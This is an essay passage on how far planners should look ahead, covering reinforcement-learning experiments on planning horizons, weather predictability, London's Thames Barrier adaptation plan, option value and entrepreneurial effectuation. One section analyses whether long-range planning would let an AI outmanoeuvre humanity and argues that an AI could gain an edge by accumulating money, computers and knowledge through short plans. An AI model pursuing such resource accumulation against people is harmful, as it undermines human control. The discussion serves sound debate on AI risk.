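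The bound shows how the trade-off behaves but is of little use for choosing a specific planning factor. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a largest reward of 1 and an evaluation factor of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, since that is the most any policy can earn. If all 1,024 policies could be best and the bound is allowed a 5% chance of error, the agent would have to try each action in each state about 2,700 times before the bound for a planning factor of 0.9 fell below 100.

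The effect appeared with far less data in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to five of the states, and set the evaluation factor at 0.99. For each environment they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. They also ran a version in which the agent tried every action in every state 2, 5, 10 or 20 times. When they judged the agent's policy by the agent's own model, a longer planning horizon always looked better. In the true environment, results improved and then got worse as the horizon lengthened, and the best horizon was longer when the agent had more data. An agent therefore has to find its best horizon by testing its plans on experience that it did not use to build the model.

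Later work confirmed the pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that intermediate discount factors did best, and that the best one rose with the accuracy of the model. Khetarpal and colleagues reproduced the result and found that reliable background knowledge can replace data. When they mixed the average of many related environments into the agent's estimates, its best horizon grew longer, even though it had no more data from its own environment.

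The agent loses by planning far ahead because it treats its estimated model as the truth, not because expected utility recommends a short horizon. An agent that considered every model compatible with its data, and weighted each by its probability, could plan over the whole evaluation horizon without expecting to do worse. That calculation is usually far too large, and a lower discount factor is a substitute that takes much less computation. In chess, too, deeper search harmed only players who treated their estimates as true values.

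The best horizon also depends on the environment. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the 2015 bound loose because it doesn't account for this. Their own bound depends, among other things, on how much the choice of action affects which state comes next. If actions have no effect on the next state, an agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. This is true of a website that recommends films if today's recommendation makes no difference to how people respond to tomorrow's. Their results also suggest that shorter horizons can help when the agent observes only part of its situation.

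The paper also uses an older result showing that in any finite environment there is a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. Someone who cares about the whole future may therefore need to plan only up to a certain distance, even with a perfect model. But finding that distance requires knowing the true environment.

A model may also be more accurate in some places than in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested programs in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A program that used the same horizon everywhere failed to learn. Another program estimated how fast the model's errors would build up from each position, and gave less weight to long predictions where those errors built up quickly. It did better than both the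 fixed-horizon program and one that used no model. People do something similar when they plan a train journey to the minute but don't plan the afternoon after they arrive.

### What a short horizon misses

An agent that plans less far ahead can undervalue information, because information often becomes useful only later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for rewards with one that also favors actions that reduce its uncertainty. In two of the tasks, a diagnosis problem and a choice between gambles, an agent must make several observations before it can tell the possibilities apart.

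With a discount factor of 0.9, the two agents behaved identically, making about six observations in the diagnosis task and two in the gambling task. With a factor of 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the gambling task. The lower factor discounted the later benefits of observations so heavily that valuing information made no difference.

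This could leave an agent stuck with a poor model. The agent is right to plan only a short way ahead, but doing so will make it undervalue the exploration that would improve the model and let it plan further.

### How far today's planners look

*HaM-World* directly tests different planning horizons. At each step, its planner simulates 128 sequences of six actions, uses the best ones to guide the next round, and repeats this for six rounds. It then performs the first action of the resulting plan and starts again. The developers varied the number of actions per sequence without changing the trained model.

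| Task | Reward when planning 6 steps | Best horizon (reward) | Reward when planning 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 steps (63.6) | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 14 steps (196.2) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 steps (254.0) | 36.0 |
| Reaching for a target | 150.6 | 6 steps (150.6) | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead instead of six took three to five times as long and made the robot perform worse on three of the four tasks.

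The developers attribute the decline to prediction errors that build up along the plan, as the 2015 analysis would suggest. But the test doesn't rule out poor search as the cause. The planner still tried only 128 sequences in each round, even though there are far more possible sequences of 20 actions than of six.

As in chess, errors matter only if they change the ranking. If every score is within e of the truth, the plan with the highest score can be at most 2e worse than the best plan. *HaM-World* compares its model with a rival, TD-MPC2, on the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. Its model had smaller errors and ranked the best plan first 33% of the time, against 15% for TD-MPC2.

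Accuracy over a few steps is nevertheless a poor guide to accuracy over many. On the finger task, the error of *HaM-World*'s model rose from 0.72 at three steps to 11.55 at 20, while TD-MPC2's went only from 3.48 to 3.90. (Each model's error is in its own internal units, so the comparison between them is rough.)

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a stranger pattern while trying to reproduce the results of LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict from images. The test environment, TwoRoom, is very simple. A dot moves around two rooms joined by a door and has to reach a goal. Singh compared three trained versions of the model on 50 goals at each distance. The table gives one-step error relative to predicting that nothing moves, which would score 1.

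| Version of the model | One-step error | Reached goals 25 steps away | Reached goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's uncorrected | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| The original developers' | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

The more accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model did best on distant ones, by a wide margin. With only 50 steps to reach a distant goal, the two more accurate models left the dot farther from it, on average, than random movement did. The evidence is weak, because each version came from a single training run and the least accurate model also differed in how many past images it used. But the result held for the original developers' own model, so Singh's training didn't cause it.

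### A better way to score the end of a plan

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that the most accurate version of these models could predict further ahead than its planner used. Its predictions 75 steps ahead had only 19% of the error of assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner used just 25 of those steps.

The problem was how the planner scored the end of a plan. It compared the model's representation of the predicted final state with its representation of the goal, and preferred plans that made the difference smaller. In an arena roughly 190 units across, this difference tracked real distance fairly well up to about 20 units. Beyond 80 units it barely changed, and past 120 it began to fall, so a plan could score better by moving the dot away from the goal. The two more accurate models had this problem. In the least accurate one, the difference kept rising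 with real distance, which would explain why that model did so well on distant goals.

Singh replaced only the measure, using a small network trained on pairs of recorded images to estimate how many steps apart they were. With this new measure, the most accurate model reached 98% of the distant goals instead of 26%. It still reached 92% when it had only 50 steps instead of 150.

A simpler replacement, which read the dot's position and measured the straight-line distance to the goal, reached 88%. The learned measure was less accurate for straight-line distance but better for planning, because it reflected the effect of the wall. For two points the same distance apart, its estimate was 24% higher if they were in different rooms.

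The measure is an evaluation function, which estimates the value of everything after the plan ends. The planner reached goals 100 steps away while looking only 25 steps ahead, because its evaluation function rated the positions it could reach by step 25. Strong chess players manage with limited search in the same way. A poor result at long range therefore does not show that the forecasts were too short.

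Model errors still mattered, especially for the learned measure. With the original developers' less accurate model, the planner reached only 34% of the distant goals using the learned measure, compared with 70% using the straight-line measure. Singh had trained the learned measure partly on imagined states to make it less sensitive to model errors, but those states drifted too far from real ones.

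All of this comes from one author and one toy environment. For the repair, Singh could train the new measure on recordings in which images up to about 100 steps apart appeared in the same run. Real long-range planners often lack that advantage, and nobody could train a measure of progress over three centuries this way.

### Whether long-range planning would give an AI an advantage

In 2022, two computer scientists questioned the common fear that AI systems with long-term goals could outmanoeuvre humanity. They argued that planning skill has diminishing returns at long range because prediction has limits. A better forecaster has a large advantage when predicting days or weeks ahead, as with the weather. Further out, many systems become chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes, and the best forecaster does no better than someone using a base rate.

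They imagined two firms, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI engineers and advisers. The second firm would get most of the benefits of AI, because AI is most useful for work that people can check when it is done, such as a program or a bridge design. If the AI chief executive could not see much further ahead than the human one, it would have no decisive advantage. They also cited the test scores of Swedish men as a sign that engineering, law and medicine demand more cognitive skill than leading a company or a country.

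The Swedish scores are weak evidence. If boards and voters also select leaders for charisma or family connections, leaders' average scores will be lower even if intelligence helps them at every level.

The most important reply is that a chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it keeps moving through the same limited range of states, as the weather does, but economies and technologies have grown for centuries without settling into such a range. An agent may be unable to predict any particular event 20 years ahead and still be confident that it will do better with more money, computers and knowledge. The two computer scientists answered that growth is the predictable part of the future, that a simple trend captures it, and that the rest is noise no planner can use.

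That answer addresses the point about forecasting but not the point about planning. As they say, it takes no great skill to know that resources will be useful. But acquiring them does take skill, and an agent can do it through a series of short plans, where being more skilled helps. Resources then serve as its evaluation function, much as material does in chess. An AI could gain an advantage without foreseeing the distant future if it were better than its rivals at reaching strong positions within its predictive horizon.

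The 2026 experiments give this reply some support, since Singh's planner reached goals four times as far away as it looked ahead. But TwoRoom is deterministic and has no rivals, so it is weak evidence about markets or politics, where other people respond to what an agent does. *HaM-World*'s results are closer to the original argument, because on three of its four tasks the robot did worse when planning 20 steps ahead than when planning six.

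The length of the tasks that an AI system can complete doesn't show how far ahead it can predict. A programmer can work on one piece of software for a week without predicting more than a few minutes ahead, by writing a little, running the tests and fixing what fails. An AI that completes the same task has shown that it can keep to a goal and correct its mistakes, but it may not have predicted any further ahead than the programmer did. A better test would be to have AI systems and people forecast the results of decisions one month, one year and five years ahead, and see how far ahead the AI's forecasts remain more accurate than a base rate.

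## The Thames flood defences: plans that change as forecasts improve

The engineers who protect London from the sea revise their plan as new observations come in, much as a robot does, but the plan covers a century and some of its steps take decades.

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London. Britain built it after a North Sea flood killed more than 300 people in south-east England in 1953, and it began operating in 1982. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, closes the gates when forecasts made hours or days ahead show that a tide could come over the river walls upstream. The agency also has to decide how high to raise the walls and when to replace the barrier, which depends on sea levels decades from now. Improving either kind of forecast costs money, so it matters which improvements are worth paying for.

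### Tide, surge and sea level

The sun and moon cause the estuary's ordinary tide, which forecasters can calculate centuries in advance, according to the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015). A storm can raise the water further, but this surge is only as predictable as the weather.

The average sea level changes slowly, so next year's level is almost certain, but the range of possible levels widens further into the future. Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol project that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and by 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). In their "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which ice sheets become unstable, the rise by 2300 is more than 15 metres.

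The Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier* explains how the operators decide when to close the gates. They can forecast dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead, and they close the gates about four hours before the surge peaks. They use a mathematical matrix that combines the tide, the surge and the flow of the river into London, rather than a single trigger level, and a duty controller makes the final decision.

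More accurate forecasts would let the operators close the barrier less often. Suppose the walls upstream can hold back tides of up to 5 metres, and the operators accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tide forecast to reach their closing level will rise above 5 metres. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, they must close the gates whenever the forecast is above 4.38 metres. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, they can wait until the forecast is above 4.69 metres.

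Forecasts that are useful only for hours can affect how many decades the barrier lasts, because each closure they prompt leaves less time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The barrier is still far below that, but Haigh, D’Arcy and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Acceleration in the Number of Closures of Storm Surge Barriers*, count 63 closures in its first 20 years and 130 in the next 20. There were 50 in the winter of 2013–14 alone.

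### Why weather forecasts fail with distance

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running a simple weather model on a computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed 0.506127 rounded to 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted away. After about two months of simulated weather, the two runs no longer resembled each other, although nothing in the model was random.

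If forecast errors doubled every two days, forecasters could gain two days each time they halved the error in their starting measurements. Error growth alone would then not limit how far ahead they could forecast. Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring the atmosphere in finer detail gains less and less time, because small patterns change faster than large ones. An error about a few clouds soon becomes an error about a thunderstorm, and later an error about a whole weather system. If the first improvement gained two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days.

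Lorenz estimated that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after two to three weeks. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used two leading weather models to test how much forecasts would improve with better measurements. Cutting errors in the starting conditions by 90% extended useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics by up to five days, from about ten days to about two weeks.

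Forecasters have been getting closer to this limit. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) notes that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. AI models have since improved forecasts further by learning from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, forecasts up to 15 days ahead and beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures DeepMind used. In February 2025, the European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its physical one.

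In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested the two-week limit using GraphCast, another DeepMind AI model. They adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. They concluded that accurate starting conditions would allow useful forecasts far beyond two weeks.

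The result is striking, but nobody can adjust today's starting conditions to fit next month's weather. Some of the adjustments also made up for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting conditions reduced the errors of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that very small errors grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so using it to test the limit would wrongly suggest that there is none.

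The barrier's operators cannot predict a surge two months ahead, so they have only the base rate for such storms at that time of year. Long-term planners need only the base rate, because the height of a wall depends on how often dangerous tides will come, not when they will come. Lorenz's limit therefore does not rule out planning for 2070, though the base rate will change as the sea rises.

People sometimes want a forecast even when they know it is unreliable. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster during the Second World War, when some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. They found that their forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

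### A planner who follows a moving target

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, used a mathematical model of a planner who can change course to test whether long-range forecasts are especially valuable when the distant future is very uncertain.

In each period the planner sets a number, such as the height of a wall. The best setting for that period is θ, which changes over time. The planner loses by being away from θ, and also by changing the setting. If X is the setting inherited from the last period and X′ is the new one, the expected payoff for the period is

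W = −½ [E(X′ − θ)² + α(X′ − X)²]

where α is the cost of adjustment. Because the change is squared, an abrupt change costs more than a gradual one. With α = 1, moving by 2 units at once costs ½ × 2² = 2, while moving by 1 unit in each of two periods costs ½ + ½ = 1. The planner adds up the payoffs from all future periods, with a discount factor of β per period.

At the end of each period, the planner receives a new forecast for each future period. The forecast for m periods ahead has a fixed precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the planner receives a forecast of θ ten periods ahead, they receive another forecast of the same θ in the next period, when it is nine periods away, and so on until the date arrives.

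The planner's best rule is to choose a weighted average of the inherited setting and all the expected targets:

X′ = aX + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

Here μ₀ is the planner's best estimate of the present target, μ₁ of the next one, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and are given by

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ)

bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ

With α = 1 and β = 0.95, a is about 0.387. The planner puts 39% of the weight on the old setting, 39% on the present target, 14% on the next target and 5% on the one after that. All the targets ten or more periods away together get less than one part in 30,000 of the weight.

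The rule depends only on the planner's best estimates, not on how uncertain they are. A planner who is sure that the target will be 1 chooses the same setting as one who thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 2, although the second expects a worse result. Expected utility therefore determines which action is best even when the planner knows very little about the distant future.

### What early accuracy is worth

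Suppose that all the forecasts add only a little to what the planner already believes, so that the benefits of forecasts at different distances can simply be added together. Millner and Heyen then compare a small gain in precision m periods ahead with the same gain one period ahead. The ratio of the two values is

Rₘ = βᵐ⁻¹ × (1/φ)ᵐ⁻¹ × [1 − (a²β)ᵐ] / [1 − a²β]

The first factor, discounting, lowers the value of forecasts about later periods. The second, uncertainty, raises it, because a forecast is more useful where the planner knows less. If φ = 1, the planner is equally uncertain about every period before seeing any forecasts. If φ = 0.9, the variance of the planner's beliefs is about 1.7 times as large for a period ten steps further away. The last factor is early warning, which lets the planner adjust gradually.

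The table gives Rₘ for α = 1 and β = 0.95.

| Periods ahead | Constant uncertainty (φ = 1) | Uncertainty grows with distance (φ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 3.26 |

If uncertainty is constant, accuracy ten periods ahead is worth about three quarters as much as accuracy one period ahead. If uncertainty grows with distance, accuracy ten periods ahead is worth almost twice as much, and the ratio never stops rising as the distance increases. On these figures, a planner facing a very uncertain future should spend everything on the longest-range forecasts available.

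### Later forecasts can replace earlier ones

That conclusion seems to conflict with the planner's rule, which gives almost no weight to targets ten periods away, but the planner remembers the forecast and can use it later. With α = 1 and β = 0.95, about 86% of the value of a ten-period forecast comes from the decision made when the forecast period arrives, and another 12% from the decision just before. By then the planner will have newer forecasts of the same target.

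An early forecast can help much less if a more precise one will arrive before the final decision, as an invented example shows. When forecasts have independent errors, their precisions (the inverse of variance) add up. Suppose the planner's beliefs about a target start with a precision of 1, and a ten-period forecast adds 1 more. If no other forecast were coming, it would reduce the variance from 1 to ½, a gain of 0.5. But if a forecast with a precision of 4 will arrive just before the final decision, the early forecast reduces the variance at that point only from 1/5 to 1/6, a gain of 0.033, which is a fifteenth as much.

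To account for repeated updates, Millner and Heyen gave the planner a fixed total of precision to divide among forecasts at all distances. They set the total equal to the precision of the planner's beliefs about the present period. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when uncertainty grew quickly with distance. When adjustment was more expensive, the planner shifted some of the total to longer forecasts. But very little went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when α was so high that the planner would follow less than a tenth of the variation in a fluctuating target.

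Long-range forecasts regain their value when new forecasts add little to what the planner already believes. In an appendix, Millner and Heyen made the planner's initial precision 50 times as large as the total to be divided, and the best division shifted towards longer-range forecasts. They consider that ratio unrealistic because people's beliefs about the future usually come from forecasts.

The fixed total includes the benefits of accuracy but not the cost of achieving it. Short-range forecasts may also be cheaper to improve, since better measurements often improve them, while better long-range forecasts may require new science.

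A period in the model is the time between one set of forecasts and the next. For the barrier's operators a period lasts hours, but for a plan reviewed every five or ten years, one to four periods would be 5 to 40 years. The model's result is therefore no reason to stop studying the sea level of the 2050s.

The model also treats errors in both directions as equally bad. If the sea is equally likely to rise by 0 or 2 metres, minimising squared losses means building a wall for a 1-metre rise. But a wall a metre too low could flood a city, while one a metre too high wastes concrete and spoils the view, so a sensible planner would build for more than the average rise. Information about the worst cases is then worth more than the model implies.

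A third difference works the other way. Millner and Heyen assume that knowing the target in one period doesn't help predict the target in the next, so that they can value forecasts at each distance separately. But measuring sea level carefully now also improves estimates for later decades, which is a further reason to pay for observation.

### When the choice cannot be revised

A later forecast can replace an earlier one only if the planner can still act on it when it arrives. The American Economic Association gives the example of farmers choosing what to plant. They cannot switch crops two months later if the weather turns out badly, so an accurate forecast in the second month cannot replace one at planting time.

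London's defences involve both revisable and one-shot choices. The operators can reopen the gates a few hours after closing them, so a forecast more than a few days ahead is of little use for that decision. A council that has raised a wall by half a metre can raise it again, though at a further cost. Choosing the site of a new barrier is close to a one-shot decision, because the piers can't be moved once they are in the river, even if forecasts of sea level in 2100 improve.

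A planner should therefore ask how long it will be before the decision can be changed, and pay for forecasts that cover about that period rather than the whole time the consequences last. A wall may stand for a century, but if the owner can raise it after 40 years without much extra expense, most of the value of forecasting comes from predicting the first 40 years.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

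In 2012, the Environment Agency and its partners published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan designed to change as forecasts improve. They completed its first full update in 2023. The plan describes several pathways, each a sequence of works that could protect London to the end of the century. All the pathways begin with the same steps (Climate London, 2021), so the agency can start on those and choose between the pathways later.

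The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out the current schedule.

| Deadline | What should be finished |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some walls downstream of the barrier by 30 to 60 cm, and choose the barrier's future |
| 2050 | Raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the chosen barrier option working, and raise downstream walls by a further 100 to 150 cm |
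| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks for ships |

Four of the seven options for the barrier have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Under these four, the agency could improve the present barrier, improve it and let flood water spread over four areas of marsh, or build a new barrier downstream at either Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options include a second set of gates and locks from the start. The agency says current sea-level projections do not justify their cost, but it expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

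The heights in the schedule are fixed but the dates can move, so if the sea rises faster than expected, the same wall has to be ready sooner. This makes forecasting easier, because planners can watch the sea approach a given height and estimate when it will get there, instead of predicting how high it will be in 2070. They need enough warning to finish the work in time.

Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* describes the plan's trigger points, the thresholds at which London would need new works. These include sea level rises of around 1 metre and about 1.5 metres. The first threshold also includes an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Raising the upstream walls delays reaching that threshold, because the operators can then let higher tides through without closing the barrier.

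Better short-range forecasts of surges could change which pathway is best, including which barrier is worth choosing for the next half century. The Environment Agency found that storing water on the marshes would work only if flood forecasts became more reliable.

The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The review it published in 2021 found that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences wear out faster. The update that followed moved the deadline for raising London's upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the choice of a barrier option from 2050 to 2040. Brand and Haigh attribute the earlier deadline for the walls partly to new climate data and partly to peaks in the tidal cycle, which their simulations of future closures took into account.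 In August 2026, a summary of the latest review, which covers 15 years of monitoring, was added to the Environment Agency's collection *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

New evidence can justify changing these dates, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change, the way they could with Berliner's chess program. In Millner and Heyen's model, the planner's best guess about the next estimate is always the present estimate. If an agency expects every review to bring its deadlines forward, it should bring them forward now. In London, one update that moved two dates in the same direction is too little evidence of such a bias, but a second update in that direction would be a reason to look for one.

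The plan also lets the agency act without knowing which option is best, because the next few steps are the same for all four leading options. These options differ little in expected costs and benefits, and those estimates are an even weaker guide to which option will look best in 2100.

### What it is worth to wait

A decision that cannot be undone has a hidden cost, which is that it makes later information useless. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974, using the example of whether to develop a natural area when people will know more later about the value of preserving it. They showed that someone who simply compares average costs and benefits will be too ready to develop. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value. (Arrow and Fisher's own term was "quasi-option value".)

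Suppose a barrier costs £10 billion, and the sea is equally likely to rise quickly or slowly. The barrier would prevent £24 billion of damage if the sea rises quickly and £2 billion if it rises slowly. Building it now has an expected value of ½ × 24 + ½ × 2 − 10 = £3 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Now suppose the planner can wait ten years and find out how fast the sea is rising. If the rise is slow, the planner builds nothing. If it is fast, the planner builds the barrier, but by then floods have caused £3 billion of damage that an earlier barrier would have prevented. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × (24 − 3 − 10) = £5.5 billion, more than building now.

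The advantage comes entirely from learning. A planner who waited ten years, learned nothing and built the barrier anyway could expect only ½ × 11 + ½ × (2 − 10) = £1.5 billion. The information is therefore worth £4 billion to a planner who waits. Waiting lets the planner learn before building, just as the saucer in Savage's omelet example lets the cook inspect an egg before using it.

Whether to wait or build now depends on how good the information will be and how much damage the delay could cause. If the evidence after ten years points to the right speed only three times out of four, waiting is worth about £3.1 billion, hardly more than building at once. With perfect information, the planner should build now if waiting would cost more than £8 billion when the rise is fast.

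Real planners can often take an intermediate step. For example, raising the upstream walls by half a metre protects London while the agency learns more about the sea, and it leaves all the barrier options open.

Option value is sometimes a reason to act early, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. If developers build houses at Long Reach, the Environment Agency may lose it as a possible site for a barrier. The agency has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and says it needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. Most of that land will turn out to be unnecessary for a barrier, but securing it allows the agency to choose later.

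### Preferring a larger set of options

In standard decision theory, a set of options is worth as much as its best option. If the agency thinks Long Reach is the better site, adding Gravesend Reach shouldn't make the set more valuable, so paying for a site it expects not to use might seem irrational.

The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that a preference for the longer list can be perfectly consistent. His theorem concerns an agent that ranks sets of options from which it will choose later, and it adds two conditions to an ordinary complete ranking. First, the agent never thinks a set is made worse by adding options. Second, if adding some options to a set gains nothing, then adding them to a larger set that contains the first one gains nothing either. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were unsure what it will want later, expected to find out, and planned to take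 the best option at that point. For a set A, its ranking has the form

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), taking the best x in A for each s

where each s is a possible later state of the agent's preferences.

Suppose Long Reach would be worth 10 if shipping on the river declines and 4 if it grows, while Gravesend Reach would be worth 6 if shipping declines and 7 if it grows. If the two cases are equally likely, Long Reach is worth 7 on average and Gravesend Reach 6.5. Keeping both sites available until the agency knows which case holds is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5. An agency that favours Long Reach should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.5 to keep the other site available.

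In this example the agency knew what might change and how likely it was, but Kreps's conditions do not require that knowledge. They concern only how the agent ranks sets of options, and the later states in the formula are a way of describing that ranking. Someone can thus prefer flexibility consistently without having a probability for each reason they might need it. But the theorem does not determine how much an agent should sacrifice for flexibility, so an agent that would give up almost anything to keep its options open could satisfy both conditions and never build a barrier.

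### Waiting too long

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier may not last as long as the plan assumes. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), officials had told ministers that it may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it closes more often than they expected. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* puts the cost of replacement at £20 billion or more.

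The plan allows 30 years from choosing an option in 2040 to having it in operation in 2070. If a new barrier took that long and London needed it between 2050 and 2060, the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030. A faster programme is possible, as the present barrier took eight years to build. However, construction began only in 1974, 21 years after the flood that prompted it.

If the government's interest rate were 3% above inflation, putting off £20 billion of spending for a year would save about £600 million. But a flood could come in a year when the new barrier should have been working. The defences protect £321 billion of residential property, and a flood that destroyed a tenth of it would cost about £32 billion. On these assumptions, and ignoring anything the agency might learn, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2 percentage points to the chance of such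 a flood. Counting deaths and damage to offices and railways would make the acceptable increase in risk much smaller.

As the years pass, the agency tends to learn less by waiting and to expose London to a greater risk of flooding. It has to act well before the danger is obvious, because it cannot build a barrier in the 36 hours between the forecast of a surge and its arrival.

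## Starting a firm: predict the market or begin with the means at hand

A new firm's market depends on what customers, suppliers and lenders agree to, and the founder can talk to them. The sea at Woolwich, by contrast, will rise by the same amount whatever the Environment Agency predicts. Business schools mostly teach founders to forecast demand and then gather the money and people the plan requires. Founders can also start with the skills, contacts and savings they already have, and find out what other people are willing to do with them.

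### Starting from means

Saras Sarasvathy, a professor at the University of Virginia, calls this second approach effectuation. She began studying how founders think as a graduate student under Herbert Simon, according to RealClearMarkets' *How Great Entrepreneurs Think...And Succeed* (2011). She published the theory in 2001.

Dew, Read and colleagues (2009) compare the two approaches to two ways of cooking in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*. One chef follows a recipe and buys what it requires, while another plans a meal around the ingredients already in the kitchen. An effectual founder works like the second chef and chooses a goal based on the means available.

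Such a founder decides how much money and time to risk, called the affordable loss, and then looks for a project that seems worth risking that much on, rather than the one with the highest expected return. Someone might stake a small part of their savings and two years of work on an idea without asking whether it will pay more than their present job.

The founder also looks for partners before settling what the firm will sell. An effectual fashion designer, for example, would sign contracts with large distributors and then design the clothes they had agreed on, rather than study the market, predict next season's taste, design clothes to match and then look for shops. Each partner brings new resources and wishes, so the plan changes as people join, and the founder makes use of surprises. *Effectuation* (Sarasvathy, 2024) describes these techniques as ways to rely less on prediction and make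 control itself the strategy.

### Founders thinking aloud

Dew and colleagues gave the same business problem to 27 expert founders and 37 business students. They chose the founders from a list of America's most successful entrepreneurs and from the winners of a national award. Each founder had stayed with a company for more than ten years and taken it public, and on average they had started seven companies.

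The product was an imaginary game about entrepreneurship. Participants first discussed who might buy it and how they would learn about the market. They then received market research figures and had to choose customers, a price and a way of selling. They thought aloud throughout, and the researchers coded the transcripts.

Fifteen of the 27 founders said they did not believe the market figures, compared with two of the 37 students. (A table in the same paper gives 14 and three.) One founder would sell instead of doing research: "I'd just go try to sell it. Even before I started production." Twenty-four founders brought up money or costs, 108 times in all, compared with only 16 students, who did so 27 times. Both groups rarely mentioned gut feeling, so the founders were not simply trusting their instincts.

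The students had worked in large organisations for about 11 years on average, but most had never started a firm. The researchers later gave the same problem to 34 executives, who averaged almost 15 years in such organisations. *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2018) compares them with the same 27 founders. The executives based decisions on market size about four times as often as the founders did. Thirteen of the 27 founders began from what they had, what they knew or people they knew, but only three of the 34 executives did.

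| Group | Different new markets the group thought of | Share who mentioned partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| 27 founders | 28 | 55% |
| 37 students | 12 | 10% |
| 34 executives | 19 | 24% |

The differences are large, but they don't show that effectuation works, because every founder in the sample had succeeded. If thousands of founders distrust market research and a few dozen of them get rich, interviews with those few dozen will make distrust look wise. The founders were also older than both comparison groups (14 years older than the executives). And someone who has already taken a company public will get early commitments from partners more easily than a beginner will.

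### A cook with £10,000

Suppose a cook with £10,000 in savings is thinking of opening a takeaway. Setting it up would cost £6,000, which the cook would lose if the takeaway failed. If it succeeded, the cook would be £15,000 better off. The cook thinks the chance of success is 40%, so opening at once has an expected gain of 0.4 × £15,000 − 0.6 × £6,000 = £2,400.

The cook could commission a market study first. Suppose the study gives the right answer with probability q, whether the shop would succeed or fail, and the cook opens only if the answer is favourable. The study then adds

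0.4q × 15,000 − 0.6(1 − q) × 6,000 − 2,400 = 9,600q − 6,000

A study that is right 75% of the time is worth £1,200, and the cook should buy it if it costs less. A study that is right less than 62.5% of the time is worth nothing, because the cook should open even after an unfavourable result. A perfect study would be worth £3,600.

Or the cook could borrow some equipment and run a food stall for eight weekends. Suppose the stall loses £1,000 and its result correctly indicates the shop's prospects 90% of the time, because buying lunch is better evidence than telling an interviewer you would. The stall is then worth £2,640 before its cost and £1,640 after it. A study at the same price would leave a gain of only £200. At these levels of accuracy, the stall is the better choice unless it costs at least £1,440 more than the study.

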